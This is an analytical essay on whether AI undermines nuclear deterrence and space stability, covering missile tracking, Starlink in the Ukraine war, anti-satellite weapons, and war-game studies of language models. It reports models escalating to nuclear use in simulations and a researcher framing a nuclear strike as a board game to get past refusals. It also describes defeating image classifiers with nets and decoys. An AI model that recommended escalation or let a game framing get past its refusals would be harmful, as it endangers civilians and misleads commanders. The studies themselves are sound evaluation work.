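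In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), the blogger pimpale argues that an attacker should avoid most of this arithmetic by striking in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines at sea would be hard to find. This is a better argument than one that relies on tracking launchers on the move, and finding launchers in known garrisons does not require AI. But a government would have to start a nuclear war without a crisis, and destroy the garrisons and silos before anyone launched in response. Any country that took the danger seriously could keep some launchers on the road at all times.

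### Nets, decoys and deceived classifiers

The main reply to Lieber and Press is that the country hiding its missiles will adapt, and many of its options are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and driving faster. By the formula above, driving at 60 km/h instead of 40 makes the search area 2.25 times as large. Tunnels and bridges interrupt tracking, and every dummy that comes out of a tunnel adds another vehicle to follow. MacDonald found that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat even his expensive radar system, and therefore thought the system unlikely to upset strategic stability. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he argued that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect launchers today.

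A country can also disguise its launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked exactly like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite picture. To counter satellites that listen for radio signals, they suggest deploying hundreds of false transmitters for each real one and using generative AI to produce the traffic.

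Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the fullest reply to the idea of a transparent battlefield, and argues that more data will not solve the attacker's problem. In a favourable review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, the work of combining observations into one consistent picture can grow faster than any computer's capacity to do it.

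The argument about computing is the weaker of the two. As Lin says, it holds for the worst possible case, and ordinary cases may be manageable, especially if an approximate answer will do. A hundred trucks on a known road network may well be an ordinary case. The argument about bad data is harder to rebut, because the defender chooses what the attacker sees. China can photograph its own launchers under nets, test the pictures with image-recognition software and change the nets until the software fails. The attacker has no such access to the launchers. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may hold back its best deceptions until a war, so the attacker's software would not have been trained on them.

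Geist therefore expects AI to help the hider more. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes the "fog-of-war machines" Geist envisions, which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. This is plausible because image classifiers are easy to fool, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that this problem had no known solution.

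Press replies that early algorithms were easy to fool but will improve with more data, since machine learning is best at finding faint patterns in noise. Deception also has practical limits. A paint pattern that fools one classifier may not fool another, and the hider does not know which one the enemy uses. A decoy must look right to a camera, reflect radar correctly, give off the right heat and imitate the activity of a real crew.

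The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Lieber and Press accept that a country can still protect its arsenal, and Press recommends a mixture of silos, mobile missiles and other systems so that no single breakthrough exposes everything. Press also notes that even people sceptical of AI concede that commanders will feel less sure their weapons are hidden. That loss of confidence could itself cause trouble, because a government can put its launchers on alert or build more of them without proof that they are visible.

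### Submarines

Satellites help much less against submarines, because seawater blocks radar and almost all light. Satellite images can show a submarine in port and reveal when it has left, but satellites can't track it once it submerges. Some analysts have suggested looking for the waves that a submerged submarine makes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving fast near the surface might raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite radar could perhaps detect if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine produces no detectable waves.

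Sound is still the best way to find a submarine. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines new technologies expected to expose submarines, including sensors in space, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improves detection. It calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely for decades. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that the same sensors can also protect submarines from the vessels hunting them.

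At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and Press writes that Moscow often did not know how exposed its submarines were. Faster research could bring such a period back. OpenAI offers a thought experiment that assumes AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. Submarine detection would then exceed what the designers of the new American *Columbia* class expected, long before those submarines retired.

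### Why the satellites become targets

If satellites threaten a country's ability to retaliate, blinding them becomes one of its first aims in a war. Fetter and Sankaran report that Russian and Chinese analysts have described attacks on satellites partly as a way to stop the United States from tracking mobile targets. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect such attacks in a conflict but think they are less likely in peacetime because they would be so provocative.

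The best time for a defender to blind an attacker's satellites is just before the defender's launchers leave their garrisons. Once the launchers scatter, the attacker must search for each one, so an attacker that sees crews preparing to leave could be tempted to strike while the launchers are still together. The defender therefore wants to hide the preparations, and a short gap in satellite coverage would be enough. If coverage stops for 20 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 560 square kilometres.

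The defender can create such a gap without destroying anything, by jamming radar satellites or dazzling cameras as they pass over its own territory. Russia apparently intends to dazzle cameras with the lasers that guard its mobile missiles. Both methods also work against large constellations.

Reversible methods make an attack less destructive but no easier to interpret. If China blinded imaging satellites to hide its launchers, the attack would have a nuclear purpose, though a defensive one, unlike the incidental attacks that Acton describes. Washington would lose sight of the launchers just as they moved, which is also what it would expect to see before a Chinese nuclear attack. If American planners had hoped to destroy the launchers, they would know they were losing the chance. An attack meant to protect China's ability to retaliate could therefore push the United States closer to striking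 first.

A country can also offset better tracking by building more weapons, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned. The paper also reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in tracking mobile missiles. Doubling the force in the earlier example to 200 launchers raises the chance that at least one survives from 63 to 87 per cent, and the attacker needs twice as many warheads. The larger force makes a disarming strike less attractive, but the rival may see only that it faces twice as many missiles.

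Lieber and Press advise the United States to avoid further nuclear cuts and to improve its counterforce weapons. They argue that when only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, equal cuts on both sides removed attacking weapons along with targets. If conventional weapons can destroy some silos, a treaty limited to warheads removes targets but leaves many of the attacking weapons in place. This argument supports avoiding cuts more than it supports improving counterforce, since better American counterforce would give China and Russia more reason to expand their arsenals. Lieber and Press acknowledge this danger but think an arms race is nearly inevitable anyway, because the same sensors and precise weapons are essential for conventional war.

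### Missile defence and the survivors of a first strike

A defence's chance of stopping all the missiles that survive a first strike depends largely on how many there are. A defence that intercepts nine missiles out of ten would let through an average of ten out of 100. If only five missiles survived the first strike, it would have a 59 per cent chance of stopping them all. Press thinks that "mopping up" the surviving missiles is becoming a real possibility for the first time, partly because new American naval radars are about 35 times as sensitive as the old ones and let a ship defend a much larger area.

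However, missile defences look more effective when the attack is assumed to be small. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing eight at each of five missiles would stop all five about 99 per cent of the time if failures were independent, but a flaw that made one interceptor miss might also affect the rest. If each missile also released nine convincing decoys with its warhead, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects. Pimpale accepts that present defences are grossly inadequate and relies on AI to make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable by the 2030s. Even if AI speeds up the design work that much, a country would still have to build, launch and test the interceptors in full view of its rivals.

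China and Russia object to this combination of a first strike and a shield. In their joint statement of May 2025, they complained that Golden Dome rejects the link between offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The argument predates Golden Dome. The Chinese scholar Cai wrote in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019) that the balance of nuclear terror had come under threat, particularly after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. That treaty had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. They include the Sarmat missile, which can approach the United States from the south, away from its main warning radars, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

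Washington used to reply that its defences were aimed only at rogue states, but it cannot say that of Golden Dome, which Trump's order of January 2025 presents as protection against any foreign aerial attack. The order also promises to guarantee America's second-strike capability. By that reasoning the shield strengthens deterrence, because an enemy could not count on destroying American forces in a surprise attack. Chinese planners can make the same argument for protecting their own missiles, but the shield weakens China's ability to retaliate.

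Another American reply is that Russia and China would have armed anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, points out that both were expanding their arsenals well before the current American nuclear modernisation. This reasonably answers the charge that new American warheads and missiles started the race. It is less convincing on missile defence, because the United States left the treaty long before China began its present build-up, although that sequence does not prove that the withdrawal caused the build-up. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, suggested that a larger arsenal might let Beijing launch conventional attacks behind a nuclear shield. A government with that aim would want more missiles whether or not the United States could intercept them.

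## Commercial constellations and data centres in orbit as targets

Companies now own many of the satellites that a government might want to disable in a war. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, had about 11,000 satellites in low Earth orbit in 2026, and Ukraine's armed forces have relied on it since 2022. Companies also plan to put AI data centres in orbit. Both developments might make war in space more likely, because they give armed forces more targets and make it less clear whom an attack is aimed at.

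### What Starlink carries for Ukraine

SpaceX and the American aid agency delivered about 5,000 Starlink terminals to Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, according to *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, by Du and Zhang of China's National University of Defense Technology. Ukrainian artillery units used the network to communicate, and a drone unit used it to find and attack Russian forces.

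By late 2026 Ukrainian forces mostly used Starlink for communications and data, while drone pilots used Starshield, a more heavily encrypted military version, to ram Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Musk says that the US government owns and controls Starshield, but the service relies on the Starlink constellation, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report. Russia therefore cannot stop the military service by attacking a few military satellites.

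Russian and Ukrainian troops have both relied on Starlink, an American network. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a Russian unit that in late 2025 used it to guide drones by video against moving vehicles on Ukraine's main supply road to western Donbas. In early 2026, new speed limits on Starlink terminals made such attacks harder, while Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. The Russian army therefore lost part of the service without anyone attacking a satellite.

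### Who decides on coverage

Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A larger dispute began on 14 October 2026, when Ukrainian drones started to lose their connection above 160 km/h. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Accounts of who ordered the limit conflict:

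| Who gave the account | Who or what was responsible |
|---|---|
| Two American officials and a Western one, speaking to Reuters | Someone in the White House |
| A senior American official | Not the president |
| Musk, on 15 October | The US military or the president |
| Later Western press reports | Musk himself |
| SpaceX in November, according to President Zelensky | A technical issue |

Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that speed restrictions on Starlink had been lifted (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026). By 12 November Zelensky was saying they were back (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). Two weeks later he told the BBC that service was normal over Ukrainian-held land but still restricted over occupied land (interview summarised in Charter 97, *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения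 Starlink для Украины*, 2026). In early December the two sides still disagreed about the cause of the restrictions (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

The limit mattered because interceptor drones have to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 of these in November, 12 times as many as in August. Ukraine could measure the limit precisely but could not tell whether a fault, a company or a government had caused it. A satellite owner has much the same difficulty when a satellite stops responding. For Russia, the episode suggests that pressure on Washington can achieve part of what an attack on the satellites would, at far less risk. China could not rely on such pressure in a war with the United States, because Washington would be very unlikely to restrict its own forces.

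### Jammers, lasers and threats

Russia has mostly responded by jamming. *Russia's Expanding EW Arsenal Rapidly Becoming Serious Threat to Starlink* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a military analyst who says that Russian forces began testing ways to disrupt Starlink almost as soon as Ukraine began relying on it. *New Russian electronic warfare system aims directly at Starlink satellites* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a newer jammer, Volna Kupol Garant, which is meant to overload the satellites' receiving antennas. If it works as described, it would affect satellites only while they were within its range, and they would recover afterwards.

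Russian officials have also threatened worse. In 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN meeting that "quasi-civilian" satellites might become a legitimate target. In July 2026 Alexei Zhuravlev, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, said that Russia could shoot down Starlink satellites from the ground. *Депутат Журавлев заявил о возможности сбивать Starlink с земли* (Mamrov, 2026) reports that he meant with the Peresvet laser. The laser would need enough power to damage the satellites themselves, because dazzling a camera would do little harm to a satellite that relays internet traffic.

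China may be interested in attacking the network as well. *Leaked Slides Show China, Russia's Plan to Destroy Starlink* (Chiu, 2026) describes slides from a closed Chinese-Russian military forum that propose measures ranging from diplomatic pressure against Starlink's expansion to physically disabling satellites. The slides show that officers or researchers have discussed the idea, but not that either government is close to adopting it.

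### The reported pellet weapon

Russia may also be developing a weapon that could hit many satellites at once by scattering metal particles in orbit. The Israeli news site Walla (2026) reports that NATO intelligence suspects Russia of working on such a weapon, which could hit Starlink and endanger other satellites. The Associated Press published a similar account in December 2025, citing findings from the intelligence services of two NATO countries that described hundreds of thousands of tiny, dense pellets. Some outside specialists were sceptical. Publicly, the weapon is only suspected, and no test of it is known.

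A rough calculation shows what such a cloud could do. If *N* pellets are spread evenly through a volume *V*, a satellite of area *A* that meets them at speed *v* is hit on average

*NAv* / *V*

times per second. Suppose there are 500,000 pellets in a layer 10 km thick and about 500 km up, which has a volume of 5.9 billion cubic kilometres. A satellite with an area of 30 square metres, meeting pellets at 10 km per second, would take a hit about once every 460 days. If 1,500 satellites flew in that layer, the pellets would hit about three of them a day.

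SpaceX could replace that many satellites, since it launched more than 3,000 for Starlink in 2025, or about eight a day, although the replacements would fly into the same pellets. Five million pellets would hit about 33 satellites a day, and SpaceX could not keep up if most hits disabled the satellite. The cloud would also be more dangerous in its first hours, before it spread out. A large constellation is therefore less secure against pellets than against missiles, but a single modest cloud would probably not destroy it.

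Russia could not confine the damage to Starlink. Air resistance would pull the pellets down through the orbits of the International Space Station, which has Russian cosmonauts on board, and China's space station. The weapon therefore makes most sense for a government that no longer cares about its partners in space.

### How Chinese researchers see Starlink

China is building networks to rival Starlink but remains far behind. By June 2026 it had launched 368 satellites for two of them, about one for every 30 of Starlink's. *Thousand Sails*, by Nystrom, Zou and Garretson, says that one of the two, Qianfan, is meant to grow to more than 14,000 satellites. *Orbital geopolitics*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, says that satellite internet has been a state priority since 2016 and that Starlink's extensive use in Ukraine surprised the Chinese military.

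Du and Zhang give the fullest account of why Starlink worries Chinese strategists. They argue that Starlink could observe any point on Earth every hour in enough detail to follow mobile missile launchers. AI would recognise the launchers in the images, and hypersonic weapons would destroy them. Du and Zhang also cite a computer simulation in which Starlink satellites intercepted more than 350 intercontinental missiles and missed none.

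These claims confuse Starlink with other satellites that SpaceX builds. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including some that carry communications for missile warning, and SpaceX has built a spy constellation for an American intelligence agency. An ordinary Starlink satellite relays internet traffic, and its electric thruster is far too weak for it to chase a missile.

Du and Zhang's argument about crisis stability is better. American planners think that a network able to survive losses keeps the peace by making an attack pointless. Du and Zhang reply that vulnerability had kept the peace, because countries that all had fragile satellites were reluctant to start a fight in orbit. If Starlink can absorb an attack, the United States has less to fear from such a fight. But the United States still depends on a handful of geostationary satellites for some of its most important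 work, so it is far from invulnerable.

Du and Zhang expect opponents to turn to cyber attack, because hacking many similar satellites costs about the same as hacking one, while the cost of destroying satellites rises steeply with their number. They also fear automation bias. If AI sorts more images than staff could check, they argue, officers will follow its conclusions step by step and may mistake a harmless picture for preparations to attack, which in the worst case would lead to an accidental nuclear war.

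The paper is partisan and portrays China as a steady opponent of weapons in space, which is hard to reconcile with China's anti-satellite missile test of 2007. The concerns it raises are nonetheless common in China. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed more than 120 Chinese sources, and Space Insider's *RAND Analysts* lists three reasons why the Chinese military sees Starlink as a threat. The military believes that the United States wants to dominate space. Its preferred approach of disabling a few key satellites also works poorly against large constellations, and it fears that these constellations could weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

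### AI computing in orbit

Companies want to put data centres in orbit because some orbits offer nearly constant sunlight, and a satellite needs no land or connection to a power grid. The first experiments are tiny compared with the plans:

| | Launched | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Starcloud: one satellite with an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres (November 2025) | Google: two test satellites by early 2027. SpaceX: up to a million satellites |
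| China | ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab: 12 satellites with AI processors (May 2025) | The same partners: about 2,800 satellites |

Starcloud used its chip to run a small Google language model. The 12 Chinese satellites can together perform about five quadrillion operations a second, according to their builders, which is roughly the peak speed of a few H100 chips. A large data centre on the ground has tens of thousands of such chips, so an enemy would gain almost nothing by destroying any of these satellites. SpaceX's figure of a million comes from its January 2026 application to the American communications regulator, and companies often ask for more satellites than they launch.

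The builders of orbital data centres have described experimental or civilian work. The clearest evidence of military interest is a more modest project called Pit Boss, a processor paid for by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It was designed to let a group of satellites analyse data and share out tasks without waiting for instructions from the ground. It is reasonable to guess that a future data centre in orbit could do the same on a larger scale, for example by finding ships in radar images and sending their positions straight to a missile crew, but this is not a documented use.

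The value of attacking such a data centre depends on how easily other systems could take over its work. Destroying the satellite would only slow the enemy down if the same software also runs on the ground, but it could save a ship from attack if the satellite processes images that there is no time to send down.

Larger satellites are also easier to hit. A satellite that used one megawatt, about enough for 1,000 H100 chips with their supporting equipment, would need roughly 3,000 square metres of solar panels and 1,200 square metres of radiators to shed the heat. A satellite that large could hardly dodge anything. In the pellet cloud described above, with its panels at random angles, it would be hit about once a week instead of once every 460 days. Splitting the computing among thousands of small satellites would avoid this, but the operator would have to link them all.

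### What the law says

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private firms, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise what those firms do. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is liable for damage the object causes to others, and Article VIII keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. The United States therefore cannot answer a Russian complaint about Starlink by saying that the network is private. But nothing in the treaty makes destroying a company's satellite an armed attack on the company's home state, which would permit that state to use force in self-defence. Governments would have to settle that question under the UN Charter, probably during a crisis.

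The law of armed conflict has no separate category for dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military uses. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object becomes a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a similar definition. A Starlink satellite that guides Ukrainian drones could meet both conditions.

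Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Starlink may serve military infrastructure but not "unequivocally offensive strikes that make it fair game". Ukraine denied using the civilian service for such strikes, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). The legal test, however, does not distinguish between attack and defence, so a network that carries an army's orders can be a lawful target even if it never guides a weapon.

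An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and choose the least harmful means available. A satellite that serves Ukrainian troops now will be over another continent in 20 minutes, serving hospitals and ships. Jamming it over the battlefield is therefore much easier to justify than destroying it, and releasing a pellet cloud would be very hard to justify.

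Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, argues that the space treaties never precisely defined a "space object" and leave AI unregulated. She proposes a treaty that bans harmful results, such as debris, uncontrolled autonomous attacks and the suppression of signals, whatever technology causes them. A drawback of banning jamming along with debris is that an attacker who expects equal blame for either has less reason to choose jamming, which is the least destructive way to stop a network that is helping the enemy.

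### Whether private satellites make war in space more likely

An attacker might think it was only damaging a company's property. Du and Zhang point out that the United States has threatened to retaliate for attacks on its satellites, possibly outside space, but has drawn no clear red line around Starlink. Russia or China could therefore attack Starlink expecting only a diplomatic protest, and provoke a military response. This mistake is less likely now that the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, because neither country can seriously regard the network as purely private.

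The war in Ukraine is the best available test, and it mostly supports the optimists. Russia has had a strong military reason to attack Starlink since 2022. It has missiles that can reach the satellites and has openly threatened commercial satellites, but it is not known to have destroyed one. It has jammed signals, hacked Viasat's ground network and flown a satellite close to a commercial imaging satellite. Russia may have held back because it fears the American response, or because shooting at a network of thousands of satellites would be futile.

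Shared dependence on space restrains some attacks much more than others. Spreading debris or pellets endangers the attacker's own satellites, while jamming or hacking an enemy's network does not. As its Qianfan constellation grows, China will have more to lose from debris in low orbit. The United States will also have more Chinese satellites to target, and its commanders have already prioritised the means to counter large constellations.

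Fear of debris can also be exaggerated. Musk warned that an attack on Starlink would set off a "domino effect" that made space unusable, and Du and Zhang fear that governments could not stop it before it became a catastrophe. But at around 500 km, air resistance removes most debris within a few years, and a chain reaction of collisions would take years or decades to develop. Debris from an attack could destroy more satellites and endanger crews, but it would be unlikely to make low orbit unusable during a war.

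Ayala Arboleda concludes in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* that private companies are neither inherently stabilising nor destabilising for nuclear relations. Much depends on what their networks carry. Russia has a reason to jam a network that connects troops in Ukraine. If the same network also carried US missile-warning data, a hack aimed at Ukrainian drones could interrupt American nuclear warning too.

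## AI advice to commanders in a crisis

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions but leave the decision to a human, and governments tend to regard them as safer than weapons that fire on their own. But the software can still influence the decision through which events it shows, how it ranks the options and how certain its advice sounds. Researchers have tested language models as leaders and advisers in simulated crises, with contradictory results. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, armed forces used AI to help choose targets quickly.

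### How software could shape a choice about a satellite

Suppose that during a dispute over Taiwan a Chinese spacecraft comes within 5 km of an American missile-warning satellite. The responsible commander consults a decision-support system that can display only ten of the thousands of reports received that day. If the software selects only reports of activity that resembles preparation for an attack, the commander sees the approach, a Chinese naval exercise and some jamming near Guam. If it also searches for harmless explanations, the commander learns that the same spacecraft has inspected four other satellites this year and left each time. The reports could be accurate in both cases, but the second selection would make an attack seem less likely.

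The software then ranks three options, using these invented estimates:

| Option | Chance of losing the satellite | Chance that the crisis escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Jam the approaching craft | 5% | 10% |
| Move the satellite away | 10% | 2% |
| Call Beijing and keep watching | 25% | 1% |

To rank the options, the AI needs a number *w* for how many times worse escalation is than losing the satellite. It can then score each option as the chance of loss plus *w* times the chance of escalation, and rank the lowest score first. Jamming ranks first if *w* is below about 0.6, moving the satellite away if *w* is between 0.6 and 15, and calling Beijing if *w* is above 15. Whoever set *w*, perhaps years earlier, has therefore made much of the decision, and the commander may never see the number.

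AI software might report an 80 per cent probability of hostile intent, but there have been so few real attacks in orbit that there is little to check that figure against. A commander who read "possibly hostile, no comparable cases" might be more willing to pick up the telephone. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong, and that the options they list may leave out more creative ones.

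The options a language model lists also depend on the question. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven system, an operator asked a model for three ways to target an enemy unit. It listed an aircraft, long-range artillery and an anti-tank team. The demonstration used GPT-NeoX-20B, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). That model is weak by today's standards, but a stronger one might also have listed only attacks in response to the same question.

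*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. They listed eight uses of AI in nuclear systems and thought that decision support, unlike uses such as research, could carry extreme risks. One speaker argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy, whereas the Pentagon sees faster decisions as an advantage.

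### Language models as national leaders

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 escalated most, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 least. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argued that simple changes to the set-up could substantially reduce the escalation.

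*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move.

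At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

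Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. In one story, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the destruction of the loser's government. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining rights with a 15-turn limit, which suggests that the deadline mattered too.

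*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a much simpler game, in which war was more likely when the players knew when the game would end. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Letting the players communicate made simultaneous first strikes less common, so a larger share of the remaining wars began with an attack by one side.

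Payne suggests that training may make models avoid concessions, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding rarely helped a model win his game. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A real leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons must also think about dead citizens, horrified allies and what happens after the war, none of which counted towards the score.

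### One model, opposite answers

Two later studies cast models as advisers instead of leaders. Neither repeats Payne's experiment, but both include GPT-5.2, and its behaviour differed enormously:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Leader, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game, enemy cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
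| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country, one question | Under 0.01% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, since a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when answering a single question. This difference cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, where the model made one choice each time.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a scenario that made launching nuclear weapons as attractive as possible. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game at no risk. The instructions never mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates are therefore evidence of what a model will do in a game that rewards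 launching, but much weaker evidence of what it would advise in a real war.

The language of a prompt can change whether a model launches. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model which language to reason in, and it launched in 93 per cent of runs with English and 37 per cent with Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. American and Japanese officers who consulted the same model in their own languages about the same threatened satellite might therefore receive different advice, though nobody has tested this with a realistic case.

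*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The scenarios put different real countries in the decision-maker's place, and each model answered every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but they recommended either using or threatening to use them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a nuclear strike significantly raised the combined rate of use and threats for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

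The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. If ten officers separately ask a model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one receives that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

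The results also depended heavily on which country the models advised. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent for North Korea, 17 per cent for Russia, 12 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But an American officer who used such a model to predict Russia's actions might get a stereotype of Russia.

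Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format leaves out options such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message to the opponent. Those may be the best options when a warning satellite has just stopped transmitting. In the smaller check, where the models could reject the whole list, they did so in 19 per cent of the escalation answers.

### Comparing models with people

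A high rate of escalation means little unless we know what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Experts and models agreed on about half of the actions.

The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether they acted out a discussion among the players or simply stated what a team would do. The simulated discussions lacked real interaction, and the models failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences. This is a serious weakness in a staff tool, because a good war game depends on participants who disagree. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

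*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six newer models and a group of business students the same briefings and choices in four simulations. This makes the comparison fair, but the students' choices are doubtful evidence of how generals would behave.

Developers replace models faster than researchers can test them, so a six-month study may describe an outdated version. A military version with its own instructions and secret documents may also behave differently from the one tested. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system that an organisation intends to use.

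None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changed a human decision. A model playing a leader acts on its own choices, but a staff officer advised by a model can ignore a reckless recommendation. A misleading summary may be harder to resist because it does not look reckless. Tao's missile-warning experiment did measure human decisions, and more participants launched a first strike when a previously reliable AI recommended one. However, the recommendation was a prepared message and did not come from a language model that could answer questions and argue. A better test would have officers respond to a damaged satellite under a deadline, some with a current model and some without, and compare their decisions.

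### Satellites in the war games

Satellites are almost absent from these experiments. Payne's seven scenarios and 30 actions mention neither satellites nor attacks on warning systems, and Touchent's game leaves them out too. In the closest example that Jensen and colleagues describe in full, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the American nuclear arsenal, and Gemini recommended threatening a nuclear response. This resembles the danger Acton describes, except that an attack on a warning satellite may not have the obvious nuclear meaning that an attack on nuclear weapons has.

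The United States has run the Schriever war games about space, with human players, since 2001, but has published few details of how the players behaved. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a public experiment on a related problem, cyber attacks on nuclear command and control, with 580 players. Some teams learned that their own systems were vulnerable, and some could break into the enemy's.

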